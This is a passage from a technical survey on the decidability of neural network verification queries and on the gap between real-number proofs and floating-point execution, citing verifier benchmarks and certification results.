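Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues planned to look for a proof without it. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still include NLReLU. However, sigmoids alone are enough if the output condition can also involve the inputs, which Isac and colleagues' definition of a query allows.

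The construction starts with reciprocals. For x between 0 and 1, add unknowns a, b and y with

σ(a) = x, σ(b) = y, σ(a + b) = 1/3

Because σ(a)/(1 − σ(a)) = exp(a), these constraints mean that x/(1 − x) · y/(1 − y) = 1/2. This simplifies to (1 + x)(1 + y) = 2, so (1 + y)/2 is the reciprocal of 1 + x. Then (1 − y)/2 = x/(1 + x), so the number c with σ(c) = (1 − y)/2 is ln x. For example, if x = 1/3, then y = 1/2, and σ(c) = 1/4 gives c = −ln 3.

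With logarithms on this range, one can multiply any two numbers between 0 and 1 by adding their logarithms. Every real number, however large, equals a fraction p/q with −1 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 0 < q ≤ 1. One can add, multiply and compare such fractions using only products of numbers of size at most 1. For a sum, the new numerator is (p1·q2 + p2·q1)/2 and the new denominator is q1·q2/2.

The function e(x) can be handled too. If x = p/q, let w = 1/(1 + x²) = q²/(p² + q²). Then w is at most 1, and e(x) is the fraction 1/exp(−w). Its denominator is the number between 0 and 1 whose logarithm is −w. A complete verifier for sigmoid networks would therefore decide the theory with the exponential function. Neither Isac and colleagues nor Bollig gives this argument, but each step is elementary algebra. Since tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, the argument also covers networks that use only tanh.

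*Other activation functions.* Isac and colleagues cite a result by Adrian Wurm that verification with Gaussian or arctan activations is at least as hard as deciding statements with multiplication. For arctan, reciprocals again explain why. The constraint arctan(x) + arctan(y) = 2·arctan(1) holds exactly when x is positive and y = 1/x. Reciprocals give squares through

x² + x = 1/(1/x − 1/(x + 1))

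and squares give products, because a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. A query on an arctan network can thus contain any system of polynomial equations, although every layer computes only weighted sums and arctangents.

### One hidden layer of sigmoids

Ivanov and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The network S shows the idea. Let X1 = exp(x1) and X2 = exp(x2). Then

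S = 2·X1/(X1 + X2) + X1·X2/(X1·X2 + e)

and the box becomes 1 ≤ X1 ≤ e and 1 ≤ X2 ≤ e. No exponential of an unknown remains, so Tarski's method applies. With a second hidden layer, the exponents would themselves contain fractions of exponentials, and the substitution would no longer remove them.

The theorem requires the input region to be a box, exp(b) to be rational for each bias b of the hidden layer, and exp(α/d) to be rational for each input limit α, where d is the product of the denominators of that layer's weights. Since e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational, a network with rational biases and limits meets these conditions only if all of those biases and limits are 0, which reduces the region to a single point. S does not meet them, because it has a bias of −1 and limits of 1.

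The conclusion nevertheless holds for all rational biases and limits. Every constant in the problem is an integer power of E = exp(1/D), where D is a common denominator. For S, E is e. Tarski's method can treat E as a symbol and eliminate everything else, which leaves polynomial inequalities in E with integer coefficients. By Hermite's theorem, E is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so computing enough digits of E always determines whether each nonzero polynomial is positive or negative.

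The theorem also requires that the output condition involve only the outputs, which is why it does not conflict with the construction from sigmoids alone. That construction can multiply numbers with one layer, but to compute exp(−w), it needs the same number w to be both a result of earlier sigmoids and the input of another.

### What a tolerance changes

For any number of layers, Ivanov and colleagues describe the verification of sigmoid networks as *δ-decidable*, and explain that relaxing all constraints by a positive rational number δ makes the problem decidable. The relaxation has to affect the answers as well. A query with relaxed constraints is still an exact query, and asking for its exact answer would raise the same difficulty with ties. In the usual definition, the algorithm returns one of two answers:

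- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original constraints have no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the relaxed constraints have a solution.

If the original constraints have no solution but the relaxed ones do, either answer is correct, so the algorithm never has to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal.

For S on the box with δ = 0.001, even the relaxed violation of the property "at most 1.97" has no solution, so the algorithm must answer "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. "At most 1.963" is also true, but the relaxed condition y > 1.962 has a solution at (1, 0), so the algorithm may answer "δ-satisfiable". As with a tolerance on the final output alone, the only possible errors are false alarms. But δ also relaxes each neuron's equation, so its effect grows as values pass through the network. In S, an error of δ in each sigmoid's output shifts the final output by up to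 3δ.

Bournez and colleagues put the tolerance only on the final output, and leave a gap between the cases. Their question is whether some input in a convex region brings the output close to a target set:

| Situation | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Some input gives an output within δ of the target | yes |
| Every input gives an output more than 2δ from the target | no |
| Neither | any answer |

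Let δ = 0.01, and suppose the target for S is "output at least c". The answer must be yes for c = 1.97, although S never reaches 1.97, and no for c = 1.99. Either answer is acceptable for c = 1.98.

This version is NP-complete. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result of the same kind for every Lipschitz-continuous activation function. Bournez and colleagues prove it for networks with only six neurons per layer, and for any activation function that is continuous, is not a polynomial, has a nonzero derivative near some point, and meets conditions on how fast it can be computed. Sigmoid, tanh, arctan, the Gaussian and GELU qualify. Softmax and attention do not, and the preprint leaves them as an open problem.

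The proof that the problem is in NP uses an input with few digits as the certificate. The checker computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 1.5δ of the target. The computed distance is at most 1.25δ in a "yes" case and more than 1.75δ in a "no" case, so the rounding cannot change the answer.

To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues start from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, rewritten so that each step updates only one of four stored numbers. They imitate each step with the activation function being studied. Four neurons carry the stored numbers forward, which works because a smooth function is almost a straight line on a small enough interval. Two more neurons approximate the ReLU. Keeping the total error at or below δ/4 preserves the answer. A tolerance therefore removes the doubt about decidability but not the worst-case hardness that ReLU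 networks already have.

### Undecidable questions

Adding the sine function to multiplication and the exponential makes the theory undecidable. Sine is 0 exactly at the whole-number multiples of π, so a formula can define π as the zero of sine between 3 and 4, then force n to be a whole number by requiring sin(π·n) = 0. With multiplication, one can then ask whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm answers this for every equation. The question uses only existential quantifiers, so it is already a verification query for a network with sine activations and layers that multiply variables.

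This argument works only if the input region is unbounded. If the sine function only receives values between −100 and 100, it has 63 zeros in that range, so only finitely many whole numbers n satisfy the constraint sin(π·n) = 0.

Repeating a layer without limit can also make the problem undecidable, even with ReLU. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, with the same layer at each step. Bollig considers recurrent networks that read strings over a finite alphabet and have a ReLU layer for the hidden state and one sigmoid output. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some string gives an output of at least 1/2.

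The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are finite-state machines that move between states at random, with fixed probabilities for each input letter. No algorithm can decide whether some string takes such a machine to an accepting state with at least a given probability. A recurrent network can compute this probability by storing the chance of being in each state.

In Bollig's example, the letter α leads to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3, and the letter β swaps the two states. The network needs a separate neuron for each pair of a state and the letter that led there. The neuron for state 1 after the letter α computes

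ReLU((h1 + h2 + h3 + h4)/3 + a − 1)

where h1 to h4 are the old probabilities, which add up to 1, and a is 1 if the current letter is α and 0 otherwise. On α, the result is 1/3. On β, the sum inside is −2/3, and the ReLU returns 0. If state 1 is the accepting state, the string α gives a probability of 1/3 and αβ gives 2/3.

The output neuron computes σ(p − θ), where p is the total probability of the accepting states. The output is at least 1/2 exactly when p ≥ θ, so the sigmoid does not contribute to the undecidability. The hidden layer needs only fractions, additions and ReLUs.

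The problem is undecidable because the strings can be arbitrarily long. Bournez and colleagues' result on four-neuron ReLU networks that run for an unlimited number of steps has the same cause. If strings have at most 100 letters, 100 copies of the recurrent layer form an ordinary feed-forward network, and the query is decidable again. Without a length limit, a verifier could try length 1, then 2, and so on. It would eventually find a string with an output of at least 1/2 if one existed, but otherwise it would never stop.

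## Real-number verdicts and the floating-point network that runs

The constraints in a verification query describe a function on the real numbers. But the deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation. The most common format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent only the even whole numbers between 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and twice that number.

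As a result, the order of operations matters. In float32:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Real arithmetic gives 1 both times. In the first line, float32 cannot represent the sum 16,777,217, so it rounds to 16,777,216. The order of additions depends on the library, and Szász and colleagues point out that on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next.

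Rounding can make a property that was proved over the real numbers false for the program that runs. For example, on the part of the box where x2 ≥ 2⁻²⁶ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸), the real-number output of N is below 2, because it is at most 2 − x2. At (1, 2⁻²⁶), however, a float32 program rounds both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 to 1, so the ReLUs give 1 and 0, and the output is exactly 2. If the program instead computes the second ReLU's input as (x1 − 1) + x2, that ReLU is active, but the output still rounds to 2.

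A verdict can therefore be wrong because the verifier makes numerical errors while analyzing the real function, or because the program differs from that function.

### Rounding and tolerances inside the verifier

Most verifiers are floating-point programs themselves. Suppose we add 2⁻²⁶ to the output of N, so that the largest output on the box is 2 + 2⁻²⁶ and the property "at most 2" is false. A verifier that computes this bound in float32 and rounds to the nearest number gets 2, and wrongly reports that the property holds. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The bound becomes 2 + 2⁻²², the next float32 number after 2, and the verifier cannot prove the property.

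Verifiers differ in how thoroughly they account for their own rounding errors. According to Szász and colleagues, MIPVerify rounds its interval bounds outward, and DeepPoly and DeepZ add error terms to theirs. MN-BaB adds a small constant in some cases, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN do not account for these errors.

The tolerances of linear and mixed-integer solvers add up across constraints. In the linear program for N with both ReLUs on, an error of τ in every constraint lets y reach 2 + 11τ. Four of the eleven τ's come from the limits on x1 and x2, and the other seven come from the equations for z, h and y. With τ = 10⁻⁶, the solver could falsely report a violation of "at most 2".

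A proof checker that computes with exact fractions can reject a false proof caused by such errors. Exact arithmetic does not solve the second problem, because the deployed program runs in floating point and does not compute the real-number function.

### One network in several deployment settings

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for the real function, and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed program. The deployed version of a property covers only inputs that the number format can represent. Because the order of additions may vary, the program might produce different outputs for the same input, and all of them have to meet the postcondition.

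They prove that soundness for the real-number network does not imply soundness for the floating-point network that runs. For example, the real sum of 16,777,216, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 is 16,777,219.75. In float32, adding the smallest first gives 16,777,220, and adding the largest first gives 16,777,222. A verifier that adds the smallest first with outward rounding gets the interval from 16,777,218 to 16,777,220, which contains the real sum but not the result of the other order. Interval bounds are guaranteed to contain the program's result if they follow the program's order and precision. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order with the most extreme result, and they suspect that this problem is NP-hard.

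For their experiments, they modified a classifier of handwritten digits to produce five networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment setting. For two of these, it depends on the precision, 32-bit or 64-bit, and for the other three on the order of operations. The researchers ran those three in eight settings, using PyTorch or Flux, on a CPU or a GPU, with 1 or 10 images at a time. Each network classified either 98.11 or 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly, depending on the setting. For one of them, processing 10 images at a time instead of 1 in PyTorch on a GPU raised the accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent.

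The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images, with an L∞ radius of 0.1. The correct result was to certify no image as robust:

| What the network reacts to | Settings in which it failed | Verifier configurations that certified no image |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of two | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest case | five of eight | 10 of 10 |
| Order, middle case | one of eight | 4 of 10 |
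| Order, hardest case | none of eight | 0 of 10 |

Verifiers that failed usually certified about 97 images, as many as for the original network. In the middle case, the four that succeeded were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them. Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck, such as unusually wide intervals, because their proofs also apply to these four verifiers.

The last row is disputable, since no tested setting made that network fail. The researchers count it because nobody can list every order that a complex system might use. They also say that anyone inspecting the modified networks would easily notice the changes. The experiment shows that a proof about the real function does not by itself cover the program, but it does not measure how often this matters for ordinary networks.

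### Verifying the C program instead

Another approach is to check the network's code with software verifiers, which model floating-point operations bit by bit. A float32 variable has 2³² possible bit patterns, so a program has finitely many inputs. The query is therefore decidable for any deterministic program with any activation function, including the sigmoid, for which decidability over the real numbers is an open question. Exhaustive testing is practical for one input variable, which has about 4.3 billion cases, but with two variables, the box [0,1]² already contains about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pairs of float32 numbers.

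Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers it never decreases. In float32 it does:

| x | \|x\| + 1 after rounding | SoftSign in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286… | 16.00000381… | 0.93749994… |

The exact denominator in the second row is 16.00000286…, which lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up. The rounding lowers the quotient by more than the larger x raises it.

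To test software verifiers, they built a benchmark of 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. In 450 programs the property should hold, and in 462 it should fail. Each of eight verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
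| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

On average, a verifier was right on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong on 3 per cent and undecided on the rest. PeSCo's wrong verdicts were false proofs, and those of the other three tools were false alarms. On average, the tools solved 42 per cent of the programs with a single layer. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 programs with reinforcement-learning networks, and it solved 80. No tool solved any of the 35 programs with networks that estimate probability densities. These two groups of networks have 64 to 512 neurons, which is small for a verifier that works with real numbers.

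Later versions have not improved steadily. ESBMC reached 231 correct verdicts in 2025, with ten wrong ones, and 114 in 2026, with none wrong.

Both groups of networks come from the yearly neural network verification competition, and the expected answers depend partly on verifiers that reason over the real numbers. When such a verifier had found a counterexample, Manino and colleagues ran it through the C program. For 2 of 208 properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in C, so they removed those two properties. When a verifier had proved the property, they had no comparable check and had to trust the proof.

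### What a margin has to cover

The results on C programs are one argument for real-valued queries. Over the real numbers, a weighted sum is one linear equation and a ReLU has two cases, whereas in floating-point arithmetic every rounded sum is a step function with a huge number of steps. The other argument is that a real-valued proof still applies to the program if the property holds with a margin larger than the rounding error.

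We can calculate how large this margin must be for N on the box. Rounding to the nearest float32 number changes a result by at most u = 2⁻²⁴ times its size, unless the result is extremely close to zero or too large for the format.

| Operation | Largest error it contributes to the output |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2, later doubled | 2u |
| x1 + x2 − 1, in any order | 3u |
| The two ReLUs | 0 |
| The final addition | 2u |

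The total is 7u, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, plus far smaller products of errors. A ReLU adds no error and never enlarges an incoming one, so this bound holds even if rounding switches a ReLU on or off. The property "at most 2.5" has a margin of 0.5, so it holds for every float32 version of this program. The bound of 2.001, proved with a thousand strips, has a margin of 0.001 and also holds. In float16, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the error can reach about 0.0034, so the proof of 2.001 does not cover a float16 program. The property "below 2" on the region x2 ≥ 2⁻²⁶ has a margin of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which float32 rounding error can exceed.

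The error allowance can go into the query. If the output condition is y > 2.499999 instead of y > 2.5, "unsatisfiable" proves the original property for the float32 program as well. For larger networks, the allowance has to cover several sources of error:

- It must hold for every representable input in the region, and for every order and precision that the program might use.
- When two classes compete, both scores have errors, which can have opposite signs and add up.
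- Converting the inputs or weights to another format, or dividing pixel values by 255, causes errors before the first layer.
- Functions such as the sigmoid come from software libraries with rounding errors of their own.
- The verifier's own rounding errors and tolerances reduce the margin that it has really proved.

The calculation must also rule out overflow, where a value becomes too large for the format, since the error bounds do not apply there.

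### A certifier that includes the rounding error

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies this idea to classifiers on L2 balls. His certifier uses the same kind of limit as the abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues. If the lead over each rival class changes by at most L per unit of distance, a lead above L·r at the reference input proves robustness within radius r. For the floating-point program, the condition is

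lead − L·r − E1 − E2 > 0

where E1 bounds the rounding error at the reference input and E2 bounds it everywhere in the ball. Murray needs E1 because he starts from the program's own rounded lead. A verifier that bounds the real lead over the whole region needs only E2, plus an allowance for its own errors.

For a sum of n products, the relevant bound is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero. It holds for any order of addition. The certifier goes through the network layer by layer, multiplies the error so far by roughly the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and adds the layer's own rounding error. These worst cases compound, so Murray also offers a tighter version that runs the network in float64 and measures the actual deviation at the reference input. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier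 proved robust for float32 networks:

| Task | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing images | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

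The network for colour photographs loses the most, although the one for 62 character classes has the same architecture. Murray explains that the photographs have larger input vectors relative to the radius, so the rounding bounds are larger compared with L·r. The certifier proves nothing for any of the networks in float16, and rounding does not reduce what it can prove in float64.

The method is sound for the floating-point program but incomplete, because a robust input can fail the check. Murray verified the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

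He also searched for ordinary 8-bit images that disprove certificates issued under real arithmetic. He found none for three normally trained float32 networks at their standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. He did find violations caused by rounding in these networks, but the ones he found occur at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. This supports the defence of real-valued queries for ordinary networks, although the search could have missed cases and the result does not extend to weights chosen by an adversary.

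### Stating the number type

The number types in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query also indicate which kind of arithmetic the query is about. Roy and colleagues explain that a query writer who chooses `real` explicitly permits real-valued reasoning and acknowledges that the verdict may be wrong for the program that runs. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout. Roy and colleagues included this option to avoid excluding most existing solvers, which reason over the real numbers.

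The type can change the answer. For N on the region with x2 ≥ 2⁻²⁶, the violation `(>= Y[0,0] 2.0)` is unsatisfiable if the type is `real`, but if the type is `float32`, the input (1, 2⁻²⁶) satisfies it regardless of the order in which the program adds.

However, the type alone does not always determine the answer. The network is stored in an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what a file computes. Manino and colleagues note that the format does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations. Two programs can therefore follow the same file but return different outputs, so a `float32` query may be satisfiable for one and unsatisfiable for the other. With the type `real`, the order of additions makes no difference.

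Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB relative to a *network theory*, a list of what any model format must supply, including its number types, the meaning of its comparisons and arithmetic, and the exact function that each model computes. Each version of ONNX would provide its own network theory, and the solver would read the version from the model file. The query language is therefore fully defined, but the ONNX part is still missing for `float32` queries. A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX, but by May 2026 it had not announced a release date.
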